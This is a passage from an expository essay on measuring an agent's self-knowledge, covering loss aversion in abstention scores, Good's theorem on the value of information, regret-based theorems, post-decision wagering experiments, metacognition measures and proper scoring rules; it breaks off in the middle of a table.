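Some measures ignore the payoff and count only how often the agent holds back when it would have been wrong. On 30 questions, ten of each kind, an agent that answered them all could expect 12 errors, with 7 on the hardest, 4 on the medium and 1 on the easiest. The ideal agent declines the hardest ten and avoids 7 of the 12. The loss-averse agent avoids 11, and an agent that refuses everything avoids all 12.

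Caution raises the score on this measure, as self-knowledge does, so the bias from loss aversion changes direction. Raising the loss-aversion coefficient from 1 to 2 adds 33 percentage points to the score, although the agent knows no more than before. Chen and colleagues' test of known unknowns has the same weakness.

Requiring consistency causes a different error. Suppose an agent knows a fact but answers one wording in ten wrongly. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten wordings right with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need to answer each wording correctly about 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues used up to ten wordings per statement in their test of known knowns, so moderate noise could explain a large part of the models' low scores.

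Requiring a correct answer to all ten wordings of a question can even reverse a ranking. If slips are independent, an agent that knows every fact but has a 10% chance of slipping on each wording passes on only 35% of the facts, which is less than an agent that knows 40% of them and never slips. With three wordings per fact, the first agent would pass on 73%. Slips are probably not independent, though. If one confusing name spoils every wording of a question, the pass rate will be closer to 90% than to 35%.

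### Good's theorem

A measure that equates self-knowledge with the extra payoff it brings assumes that knowing more never lowers the agent's expected payoff. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this for rational agents in 1967. It shows that an agent that can get free information before a decision should expect to do at least as well by getting it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson anticipated it in 1931.

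Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, work through the proof with a bet on a horse that has the same payoffs as the question game: gain 1, lose 1 or stay out. The key step is an inequality. If k is what the agent might learn, then

Σ P(k) × max EU(act given k) ≥ max Σ P(k) × EU(act given k).

On the left side, the agent learns k and then picks the best act for that case, while on the right it picks one act for all cases. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent could still choose that one act in every case. In the question game, the left side is 1/3 and the right side is 0.2.

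The theorem is about averages, so true information can still mislead on a particular occasion. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which a person considers sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. The person would stay in, because going out is worth only 7 on average. On learning that it is not raining, the person goes out, because the average is now 10. If it is windy, the person gets 6 instead of the 8 they would have got without the information.

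The proof assumes that the information is free and true, and that exactly one of the possible pieces of information is true in any situation. The agent must maximise expected utility. It must also update by conditionalising, which means that its new probability for a statement is its old probability for that statement given what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow point out that the agent must know in advance that it will update this way. Looking must not change how well any act would turn out.

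That last condition can easily fail when the information is about the agent itself. Telling people that they usually fail may make them fail more often. Suppose the news lowered an agent's chances from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent knew its new chances. A perfectly rational agent would then answer only the easiest question and earn 0.4/3 = 0.133, less than the 0.2 it would have earned without the information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) mentions a similar problem in which other people react to someone's getting information, which can leave everyone worse off.

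Ahmed and Salow describe a failure that involves self-knowledge more directly. An agent glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, and the glance is accurate only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses. When the number is even, the same reasoning leads it to bet on odd, and it loses again. The agent updates correctly and maximises expected utility, but it doesn't know what its evidence is. If it knew that its evidence was "52, 53 or 54", it could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have evidence without knowing what it is, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the answer isn't obvious.

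The theorem also fails for some risk-averse agents. Pettigrew illustrates this with a lottery of 100 tickets from the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure £1 million to a gamble that pays £1 million on 89 tickets, £5 million on ten and nothing on one. They also prefer £5 million on ten tickets to £1 million on eleven. If they learned that their ticket was not one of the 89, both problems would become the same choice, between a sure £1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million. Whichever they chose would reverse one of their original preferences, so in one of the two problems they would rather not find out whether their ticket is one of the 89.

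### An agent that earns less for knowing more

Even a small departure from the researcher's assumptions can make self-knowledge appear harmful. If the hardest questions are removed from the game, half of those left have a 0.6 chance of being answered correctly and half have a 0.9 chance. A rational agent answers them all, whether or not it can tell the two kinds apart, and earns an average of (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 per question.

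A loss-averse agent with a coefficient of 2 that knows only its average chance of being right, 0.75, also answers everything, because 0.75 is above its threshold of 2/3. Once it learns its success rate on each kind of question, it declines the questions where that rate is 0.6, and its payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.8/2 = 0.4. If we defined self-knowledge as the payoff with this information minus the payoff without it, the agent's self-knowledge would be −0.1.

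Good's theorem still holds for this agent when we use its own utilities. In those utilities, answering everything is worth (−0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.25, while answering only the easy questions is worth 0.7/2 = 0.35. The agent is right to want the information and uses it well, and it scores lower only under the researcher's payoffs.

Another agent could suffer the same fall because of its beliefs. It has no loss aversion, but it overreacts to news, moving its belief twice as far as it should. When it learns that its chance of success on some questions is 0.6, its belief moves from 0.75 to 0.45 and it declines those questions, so it also earns 0.4. A third agent, with accurate beliefs and ordinary preferences, could lose the same amount because it habitually refuses whenever it sees a success rate below 70%.

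*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) studies agents that update badly. In one example, an agent can stay out and get 0, or take a bet that wins 20 or loses 30, which is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 0.6. The agent initially puts that chance at 0.5. A favourable signal should raise its belief to 9/16, which isn't enough to justify betting, but the agent overreacts, moves to 5/8 and bets. At the correct probability, the bet is worth 20 × 9/16 − 30 × 7/16, or about −1.9. The agent would have done better with no signal, because it would have stayed out and got 0.

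Underreaction is safer, because an agent that moves only part of the way towards the correct belief never does worse on average with information than with none. But it can do worse with detailed information than with rough information. In Whitmeyer's example, the agent moves its belief half as far as it should. A rough signal should take its belief to 0 or 3/4, and the agent still makes the right choice each time, earning 5 on average. A finer signal should take its belief to 0, 5/8 or 7/8, but when the correct belief is 5/8 the agent moves only to 9/16 and misses a worthwhile bet, so it earns about 4.6 on average.

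Whitmeyer proves that, among updating rules that distort correct beliefs in a fixed way or not at all, only correct updating ensures that more information never makes an agent worse off and sometimes makes it better off. Whitmeyer evaluates the agent's choices using the correct probabilities. Judged by its own beliefs, an agent never seems worse off with some information than with none, because any change of plan looks like an improvement to it. Asking an agent whether information about itself was useful therefore won't reveal that the information made it worse off.

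### Splitting the shortfall

The agents that fell from 0.5 to 0.4 had different faults: an unexpected utility function, wrong beliefs and a faulty choice rule. A researcher who knew an agent's beliefs and utilities could divide its shortfall among these causes. Let V be the average payoff of a policy, using the researcher's payoffs and the true chances. Then

shortfall = [V(best) − V(beliefs)] + [V(beliefs) − V(own)] + [V(own) − V(actual)].

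Here "best" is the policy of a rational agent that knows the true chances. "Beliefs" is the policy that would maximise the researcher's payoffs if the agent's beliefs were correct. "Own" is the policy that maximises the agent's own utility given those beliefs, and "actual" is what the agent does. The three brackets measure the losses from wrong beliefs, from a utility function that differs from the researcher's payoffs, and from a faulty choice rule.

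In the original game, the agent with all three faults has wrong beliefs that lower its value by 0.133, from 0.333 to 0.2. Its different utility function raises the value by 0.133, back to 0.333, because loss aversion cancels the overconfidence. Its choice noise then lowers the value by 0.093, to 0.241.

However, the division depends on the order of the steps. If the researcher changes the utility function first and the beliefs second, the method attributes a loss of 0.067 to loss aversion and −0.067 to overconfidence. The total is the same, but overconfidence now appears to help. When faults interact, no single number measures the loss from one of them. It is a separate question whether these terms can be calculated from choices alone.

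Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a two-part version of this split. Their prompts specify the loss for each outcome and ask a language model for a probability and, separately, for a decision. The first part, belief loss, is the loss from following the stated probability instead of the correct one. The second, the optimisation residual, is the extra loss from the model's actual choice. It includes the effect of any difference between the specified losses and the model's own preferences. The residual can be negative, for instance if the model acts on a better belief than the one it states.

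The benchmark's problems are synthetic, so the correct probability follows from the examples in the prompt. Each example has up to five yes-or-no features, and the model decides at nine thresholds. For models that handled the simplest problems perfectly, wrong beliefs caused most of the loss on harder ones. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even on the simplest problems, but with a medium amount of reasoning it made no mistakes on them that lowered its utility. These problems are about outside events, but the same calculation would work for a model's own chances of success if the researcher knew them.

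*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) divides the loss from belief errors more finely, into losses from starting with the wrong beliefs, misreading the new information and updating on it incorrectly. A fourth kind of loss comes from failing to choose the best action, which includes lapses of attention. People may also misunderstand the task, which can contribute to all four. In the question game, someone who hadn't noticed the penalty for wrong answers would answer everything and score 0, just like the overconfident agent.

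Experience corrects some wrong beliefs more easily than others. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. The tribe never skips the ritual, so it never sees evidence against its belief. Similarly, an underconfident agent in the question game that believes its chance on the medium questions is 0.45 abstains, gets the 0 it expected and never finds out that it would usually have been right. An overconfident agent answers, so it sees its mistakes. After enough feedback, a low score is therefore more likely to reflect underconfidence than overconfidence, at least for agents that learn from results.

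### Agents that are nearly rational

No real agent is perfectly rational, and conclusions about perfectly rational agents do not always hold, even approximately, for nearly rational ones. Earlier work had shown that the ability to rewrite itself is harmless for a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calculates the worst possible losses when the choices, utilities or beliefs of such a self-modifying agent are slightly wrong.

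Suppose each error has size 0.01 and the agent discounts the future by 10% per step, so that the most it can gain is 10. By the formulas, the agent loses at most 0.2 if its utility function is slightly wrong, and at most about 1.7 if its beliefs are. If its choices are slightly suboptimal, it loses only 0.01 at first, but it may choose to turn itself into a worse agent, which then makes worse modifications. By step 67 it could have lost everything. These are worst cases, and the loss grows only through self-modification, so it doesn't grow in the question game.

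Suppose that in the question game a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and abstaining scores 0. If the agent's true chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − t on average, so a rational agent answers whenever t is below p. Let q be the value of t at which a real agent stops answering. When t is between p and q, the agent makes the wrong choice and loses the distance between t and p, so its largest possible loss is the gap between p and q. If the agent never loses more than δ at any t, q must therefore be within δ of p.

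This test reveals the faults that cancelled at a threshold of 0.5. On medium questions, the overconfident, loss-averse agent keeps answering until t reaches 0.85/1.15, or about 0.74, though it should stop at 0.6, and its loss reaches 0.14. The switching point still doesn't show how much of the gap comes from beliefs and how much from preferences. But if the losses are small at every t, any faults must be small or nearly cancel across the whole range.

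Average losses are less informative than worst-case losses. The agent's loss averaged evenly over all values of t is (p − q)²/2, so an average loss of only 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 0.14 between p and q, about the size of the gap in this example.

More general theorems apply the same idea to an agent's knowledge of the world. They use regret, which is how much less expected utility an agent gets than it would with the best policy. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent with low regret across many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. This result depends on the variety of conditions, just as the question game depends on the range of thresholds, because one good performance would prove much less.

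Other theorems keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent which reliably achieves goals with many steps must have learned how its actions change the world. The more steps it can handle, the more accurate its model must be. An agent that considers only the next step is an exception, because it can act optimally without the model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces worst-case regret with average regret, which is easier to measure, and finds the same exception. Deciding whether to answer a single question is a one-step choice, so these results don't apply to it.

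*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) is about how to get an AI system to report what it knows about facts that its developers can't observe. It uses the 2024 theorem to connect near-optimal behaviour with correct belief, and defines a capability threshold as a limit on regret, δ*. An agent clears the threshold if its regret stays below δ* under every shift in the environment that the theorem covers.

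There is a proof that, for some δ* above zero, any agent that clears the threshold will always make correct best guesses about the variable, even if the agent isn't perfectly rational. The proof first shows that the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most a constant times its regret. If what the agent observes settles the answer, the true probability of the right answer is 1, so once the error is below 1/2, the agent gives that answer a probability above 1/2 and considers it more likely than any other.

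The guarantee covers only questions whose answers the agent's observations determine. In the game, the kind of question doesn't determine whether the agent will be right, since it fails a tenth of the time even on the easiest kind. A correct best guess is also little evidence of calibration, because an agent that was only 51% confident in every right answer would still guess correctly every time. The intermediate step is more useful for self-knowledge because it limits the error in the agent's probabilities even when the outcome is uncertain.

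The theorem covers almost all environments with a single decision, provided that the best policy depends on the state of the world and the decision affects only the agent's utility. It also takes the agent's utility function as given. An agent that is loss-averse in a way the researcher hasn't noticed could therefore have high regret under the researcher's payoffs but none under its own utility function.

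Friedl and colleagues prove that the regret threshold exists but do not give its value. The constant in their bound grows with the number of variables that influence the answer and the number of values they can take, so the threshold may be very small in a complicated environment. A researcher who measures an agent's regret at 0.01 cannot tell from the theorem whether that is low enough. A finite set of tests also cannot establish that regret stays below the threshold under every shift.

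## What do experiments with people show about bets and paid reports?

The faulty agents described so far were invented, so their faults could be given any size. Researchers have also measured such faults in people. Psychologists have had people bet on their own answers, and economists have paid people for stating probabilities. Both used payments to get people to reveal what they know, but the payments themselves changed what people did.

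### Betting on one's own answer

In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed post-decision wagering as a direct measure of awareness. A person makes a decision, such as which of two patterns was on a screen, and then stakes money on it. She wins the stake if she was right and loses it otherwise. If she knows that she is right, she should stake a lot. If her answers beat chance but her bets don't separate the right ones from the wrong ones, Persaud and his colleagues conclude that she has knowledge she is not aware of.

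Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for preferring bets to questions. First, people may not bother to say exactly how sure they feel, and money gives them a reason to. Second, answers can depend on the questioning and on how each person understands words such as "aware" and "confident", whereas someone placing a bet only has to understand how betting works. For example, in 1911 Édouard Claparède described an amnesic patient who denied remembering that he had pricked her with a hidden pin, but still pulled her hand away from him. When he kept asking why, she said that you never know who might have a pin in his hand.

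The best-known participant, GY, has blindsight, which means he can tell stimuli apart in the blind part of his visual field without the experience of seeing them. He bet either 1 or 2 on each answer. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) reports that he placed the high bet after 48% of his right answers in the blind field. The researchers who proposed the betting test treated 50% as chance and took his score as evidence that he was unaware of being right.

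But 50% is a poor baseline. Someone who knows nothing about his own accuracy could bet high every time or never, and so score anything from 0% to 100%. The useful comparison is between how often he bets high after right answers and how often he does so after wrong ones. If he bets high after 48% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, he knows a good deal about when he is right. If both rates are 48%, his bets contain no information about when he is right.

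### The objection from loss aversion

If a person has a chance p of being right, a stake of w earns w(2p − 1) on average. Someone who cares only about the average does better with the high bet whenever p is even slightly above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every stake earns zero on average, so there is no reason to prefer the low one. A low bet should therefore mean that the person has no confidence in the answer.

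People don't bet like this. *Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) mentions an earlier study in which people could stake one, two or three tokens. They were more accurate when they staked two than when they staked one, so they must have had some confidence in their two-token answers and, by the argument above, should have staked three on them.

Schurger and Sher argued in 2008 that loss aversion could explain the low bets. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 2, a person bets high only if she thinks her answer is more than 2/3 likely to be right, the same threshold as for answering in the question game. Someone who knows she is right 60% of the time would then bet low on every trial and appear not to know that her answers beat chance.

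Persaud accepts that the method requires assumptions about how people value money, but answers that control experiments on the same person can solve the problem. If GY bets high in his sighted field and not in his blind field, a general dislike of losing can't fully explain the difference. But suppose a person with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 is right 95% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other, and knows both figures. He will always bet high in the first condition and never in the second. The contrast reflects a real difference in confidence, but it doesn't show that he is unaware in the second condition.

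Clifford and colleagues made a related criticism, showing that a simple model could reproduce GY's bets using the same sensory evidence for the bets as for the answers. Persaud replies that GY must then have used the evidence differently, since he made the profitable decision when answering but not when betting. Persaud argues that this difference is hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. Loss aversion explains it quite easily, though, because choosing the size of a bet involves a trade-off between gains and losses, while picking the more likely of two answers does not.

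Anil Seth also raised a more philosophical objection, that no behaviour can measure consciousness directly. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2008) replied in *Commentary to Note by Seth* that experiments show what the bets measure. Whether someone knows that an answer is probably right is a narrower question, and loss aversion is an objection to using bets to settle it, whatever one thinks about consciousness.

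### Raising the stake

Fleming and Dolan tested the objection by changing the stake while keeping the task the same. Thirteen people briefly saw a four-letter string, with a mask that made it hard to read, and decided whether it was a word. The non-words were words with one vowel changed. The researchers first measured how long each person needed to see the letters to be right 79% of the time, then showed the letters for 100%, 80% or 50% of that time.

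After each decision, the person bet either 50p or a higher amount, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. They won the stake if their answer was right and lost it if it was wrong. The researchers paid out on one randomly chosen trial per block, which let them offer large stakes while giving people a reason to take every trial seriously.

As the stake rose, people placed the high bet less often after right answers, even when the letters were easiest to see. The size of the stake made no detectable difference to how well they told words from non-words, so it should not have changed their bets if bets measured awareness directly. By the proposers' measure, people were less aware of the same words when they were offered £10 instead of £1.

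Two different changes could produce this drop. People might become more cautious about all their answers, or they might get worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates the two. Let H be the share of right answers that get a high bet, and F the share of wrong answers that do. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and

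criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Sensitivity is a measure of discrimination, and the criterion is a measure of caution.

For example, one person bets high after 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. At a larger stake, the same person bets high after 45% and 18%. The sensitivity is about 0.8 both times, so the bets are equally informative, but the criterion rises from −0.14 to 0.52 as the person becomes more cautious. A researcher who counted only high bets after right answers would see a fall from 70% to 45% and wrongly conclude that the person had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

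Most of what Fleming and Dolan found was a shift of this kind. The criterion rose with the stake at all three levels of visibility, as their model predicted. In the model, a person bets high when

p / (1 − p) > s × (Aᵗ − Bᵗ) / (Aʳ − Bʳ),

where A is the high stake, B is the low stake and s is the loss-aversion coefficient. The exponents r and t, both between 0 and 1, determine how quickly extra money loses its importance, r for gains and t for losses.

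If r and t are equal, the fraction is 1 and the stake drops out. A loss-aversion coefficient alone therefore makes people equally cautious at £1 and £10. Fleming and Dolan required t to be larger than r, so that the pain of losing grows faster with the stake than the pleasure of winning. With invented exponents of 0.7 for gains and 0.9 for losses, s at 2.74 and the stakes in pounds, the threshold for the high bet rises from 0.77 at £1 to 0.82 at £10.

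Fleming and Dolan estimated an average of 2.74 for their participants, with individual estimates ranging from 1.94 to 4.53. If the two exponents are equal, the least and most loss-averse participants have thresholds of 0.66 and 0.82, so they would place different bets when each is 75% sure of an answer. A model without the coefficient fitted the bets much worse, even after a penalty on the fuller model for its extra parameter.

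### The part the model did not predict

According to the model, raising the stake should leave sensitivity almost unchanged or increase it slightly. But at the lowest visibility, sensitivity fell from 0.91 with a £1 bet to 0.50 with a £10 bet. For someone who is neither cautious nor bold, a sensitivity of 0.91 means betting high after about 68% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. At 0.50, the figures are about 60% and 40%. With the larger stake, people read the letters as well as before, but their bets were less informative about their accuracy.

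Fleming and Dolan considered whether the prospect of a large bet interferes with how people monitor their own performance. Earlier research had found that large rewards can make people do worse. But such interference might also be expected to make people worse at reading the words, and their reading did not get worse. Fleming and Dolan left the question open.

The fall may be partly an artefact of adding 0.5 to every count, which the researchers did to avoid infinite values of z. With this correction, a participant who stopped placing £10 bets on the hardest trials would get a sensitivity of about zero, whatever they knew. Whether this happened often enough to matter depends on the individual counts.

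As further evidence that the drop was not a by-product of caution, Fleming and Dolan report that the share of bad bets (high on a wrong answer or low on a right one) was 34% with the £1 bet and 45% with the £10 bet. This is weak evidence, because people who are right more often than not can make more bad bets just by betting low more often. For example, someone who is right 79% of the time and always bets low makes a bad bet 79% of the time.

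Still, the result suggests that correcting for caution may not be enough. The loss-averse agents in the question game kept all their self-knowledge and only used it differently. If large stakes also make people worse at judging their own answers, the payoff changes the self-knowledge it is supposed to measure.

### Bets compared with plain confidence

Dienes and Seth compared bets with ordinary statements of confidence. Seventy students memorised strings of letters that followed complicated rules, and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. After each judgement, 40 of them bet one or two sweets on it, and the other 30 said whether they were guessing or had some confidence. Both groups judged about two-thirds of the strings correctly.

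In the betting group, answers with a high bet were 10.5 percentage points more accurate than answers with a low one. In the other group, confident answers were 15.2 points more accurate than guesses. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the data make a sizeable advantage for betting unlikely. Bettors also chose the low option more often, 63% of the time against 46%. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) describes a later comparison by Sandberg and colleagues, in which ratings of how clearly people saw a stimulus tracked their performance best, followed by confidence ratings and then bets.

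Fifty of the students also said what they would pay for a ticket in each of two ten-ticket lotteries, with prizes of £10 and £100. A low price indicates risk aversion. Among the 30 who had bet, those who offered less for the tickets scored lower on sensitivity (a correlation of 0.52). Among the 20 who had stated their confidence, the correlation was −0.28 and not significant. Risk-averse people therefore seemed to know less about their own knowledge when it was measured by betting.

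The more risk-averse bettors were also less accurate when they bet high. Caution alone should make their high bets more accurate, because a cautious person saves them for the surest answers. Dienes and Seth suggest that such people may be most anxious when they bet high. The sample is small, but the finding is consistent with the fall in sensitivity at £10.

Bets are hard to correct for risk aversion, even when researchers measure it separately. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* measured each person's risk aversion and used it to predict their bets in the Iowa gambling task, a card game in which people gradually learn which decks pay best. Risk aversion explained only part of the betting. The separate measurement was also uncorrelated with the risk aversion people showed in the game, so it would have been a poor basis for correcting their bets.

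### A bet with nothing to lose

Dienes and Seth's second experiment removed the possibility of loss. After judging a string, each of 30 students drew one of two face-down cards, one of which was worth a sweet. The student then chose whether to rely on the judgement or the card. Relying on a correct judgement or a winning card earned a sweet, and otherwise nothing happened.

If a sweet has utility u and no sweet has utility 0, relying on the judgement is worth p × u and relying on the card is worth 0.5 × u. The judgement is therefore better whenever p is above 0.5, however much the student likes sweets, hates losing or dislikes risk, because both options offer the same prize and differ only in the chance of getting it. With two winning cards out of three, the threshold would be 2/3, so a series of choices with different proportions of winning cards could locate a person's confidence quite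 closely.

The students relied on the card only 28% of the time. Their judgements were right 58% of the time when they relied on the card and 75% of the time when they relied on their own judgement. This 17-point gap was about as large as the one for stated confidence.

Dienes and Seth found a correlation of only 0.04 with risk aversion and say they can rule out any above 0.11. But their interval, −0.03 to 0.11, is much too narrow for 30 people. The usual formula gives about −0.33 to 0.39, so a moderate effect is still possible. The better reason to trust the method is that the value of the prize doesn't affect which option a person should choose.

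The 58% also gives the 2007 proposers some support. These students in effect preferred a fair coin to judgements that were more accurate, and loss aversion can't explain that preference. They seem to have known something about the strings without knowing that they knew it, unless they misunderstood how the cards worked.

The same idea would remove loss aversion from the question game. The agent would choose between answering, which wins a prize if it is right, and taking a ticket that wins the same prize with probability t. These payoffs would replace gaining 1, losing 1 or getting 0. Any agent that maximises expected utility should answer when its chance of being right is above t. Overconfidence and choice noise would still distort the result.

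Other researchers, including Schurger, who had raised the objection, have kept the ordinary bets and tried to reduce the problems they cause. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, Schurger, Kim and Cohen (2015) used stakes of 5 and 20 cents and told people that they could always bet high but should avoid always betting low. They also used sensitivity for their main comparisons and checked that changes in the overall rate of high bets couldn't explain them.

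### Comparing people with an ideal observer

Sensitivity, like other measures of discrimination, tends to be higher on easy tasks, so a person may appear to have less self-knowledge simply because the letters were harder to see.

Maniscalco and Lau's solution was to compare each person with an ideal observer doing the same task. The ideal observer makes the same kinds of error but bases its confidence on all the evidence behind the answer, without adding noise. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) explains the calculation, which starts from d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart. d′ is 0 for pure guessing and 1.5 for about 77% right answers in a two-way choice when neither answer is favoured.

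For an ideal observer, d′ determines how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the person's actual d′.

Suppose someone has a d′ of 1.5, but her confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones only as well as an ideal observer's would with a d′ of 1.2. Her M-ratio is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, which is about the median that Guggenmos found in a large database. The ratio would be 1 if her confidence reflected all the evidence behind her answers, so a lower ratio means that her confidence reflects only some of it. Like the score in the question game, the M-ratio compares a real agent with an ideal one, but it uses no payoffs, so a preference for safe bets need not lower it.

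Guggenmos found that the ratio depends somewhat on how hard the task is, although it is supposed not to. In simulations with noisy confidence reports, it dropped towards zero as performance approached guessing, and it declined slightly at high performance. In the database, it fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. Some values were also hard to believe. Among people with at least 400 trials each and reasonable performance, 2.4% had a negative ratio and 4% had one above 1.5.

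### How good are the measures?

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six existing datasets. The measures include the area under the ROC curve, meta-d′, the M-ratio and several new variants. All of the measures concern discrimination, and none uses payoffs.

To check validity, Rahnev altered a small share of trials, lowering the confidence by one point if the answer was right and raising it by one point if it was wrong. A valid measure should then fall, and all 17 did. In one dataset, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2% of the trials altered, and to 0.72 with 6%. Validity in this modest sense means that the measures respond to the information in people's confidence, though other things may affect them as well.

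Task difficulty was one of those other things. The table shows the effects of an easier task and of higher average confidence on five of the measures, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| Area under the ROC curve | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | +1.81 | +0.54 |
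| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | +0.43 |

Making the task easier greatly raised the uncorrected measures. Dividing them by what an ideal observer would achieve removed most of the effect, while subtracting it overcorrected. The second column shows whether using confidence ratings avoids the problem of caution. For this column, Rahnev recoded the same ratings so that they leaned towards the top or the bottom of the scale. The M-ratio still rose a little when the recoding made people seem more confident overall, although their answers were the same.

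Rahnev also examined whether a person gets the same score twice. Within one set of data, scores from the odd and even trials agreed well with at least 100 trials, but scores from different days agreed poorly. Seventy people did the same task on six days, and with 400 trials per estimate the M-ratio had a reliability of 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement and values below 0.5 usually count as poor. With 50 trials it was 0.16. The most reliable measure, at 0.75, was the difference between average confidence when right and when wrong.

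The most repeatable measures are thus among those that depend most on task performance, probably because people's skill at the task is fairly stable, so a measure that partly reflects skill will be stable too. A precise measure can still have low reliability across days, because people's insight into their own answers may change from one day to the next, or people may differ so little that small fluctuations change their ranking. Whatever the cause of low reliability, one session is weak evidence about whether one person has more self-knowledge than another.

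### Paying for a stated probability

A choice between two bet sizes gives only a rough idea of someone's confidence. Economists often ask for a probability instead and pay according to its accuracy. A payment formula is a proper scoring rule if stating one's true belief maximises the expected payment.

The quadratic rule is the standard example. A person believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The researcher pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − q² dollars if it doesn't. The expected payment is

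p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it costs the person nothing when q equals p. An honest report is therefore best for anyone who is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average payment matters to them. This payment rule is the Brier score expressed in money. The incentive is weak, though, because a report that is off by 0.1 costs an average of one cent out of a dollar.

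Now suppose the person is risk-averse and the utility of x dollars is √x. The best report maximises

p × √(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) × √(1 − q²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(1 − q) / √(1 − (1 − q)²) = (1 − p)q / √(1 − q²).

For p = 0.90 the solution is q ≈ 0.83. An honest report pays 99 cents if the event happens and 19 cents if it doesn't. Reporting 0.83 pays 97 or 31 cents, so the person gives up two cents in the likely case to gain twelve in the unlikely one.

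If the agent in the question game had these preferences and a researcher paid it by this rule for stating its chance of being right, it would report chances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as about 0.35, 0.58 and 0.83. It would look overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the rest, even though it knew its chances exactly. Its discrimination would be unaffected, because the reports keep the same order.

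### Correcting the reports

If the distortion is regular, a researcher can undo it. In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) developed a correction for risk attitude and for probability weighting, a tendency to act as though some probabilities were higher or lower than they are. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) extended the approach to several theories in which people do not maximise expected utility.

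A researcher first asks each person about events with known chances, such as the roll of a die, and pays by the quadratic rule. This shows how the payment distorts that person's reports. If someone reports 0.83 for an event with a chance of 0.90, the researcher later reads that person's 0.83 as 0.90 for an event whose chance nobody knows. The researcher does not need to decide whether the distortion comes from risk aversion or from something else.

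Offerman and colleagues' instructions asked participants to give probabilities as percentages, using the example of whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. Their experiment showed that the correction is feasible but laborious, because each person needs a separate correction curve based on many questions about known chances. The correction also fails where the curve is flat. If someone reports 0.5 for every chance between 0.4 and 0.6, no correction can recover which one they meant.

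When applied to self-knowledge, the correction also assumes that people treat a 70% chance of having the right answer like a 70% chance of drawing a winning ball. But people may prefer bets on their own knowledge to bets on chance, or the other way round, and a curve based on dice would not reveal this. The theories that Offerman and colleagues used allow for attitudes to unknown chances, but the corrected report then still partly reflects those attitudes, and the researcher has to separate them from belief.

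### Paying with chances of a prize

Another approach is to change the payment so that risk attitude cannot matter. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, pay people with a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money, and use the quadratic formula to set that chance. Because a person either gets the prize or doesn't, expected utility rises linearly with the overall chance of winning, whatever the shape of the utility function. The no-loss bet works for the same reason.

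*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people tell the truth under this rule. Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and then reported how likely red was. Their first report in each of ten rounds required no calculation, because they had just read the right answer. The prize was $8. The table gives the chances of winning for each report, and the last column gives the overall chance when the true probability of red is 0.8.

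| Reported chance of red | Wins if red | Wins if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
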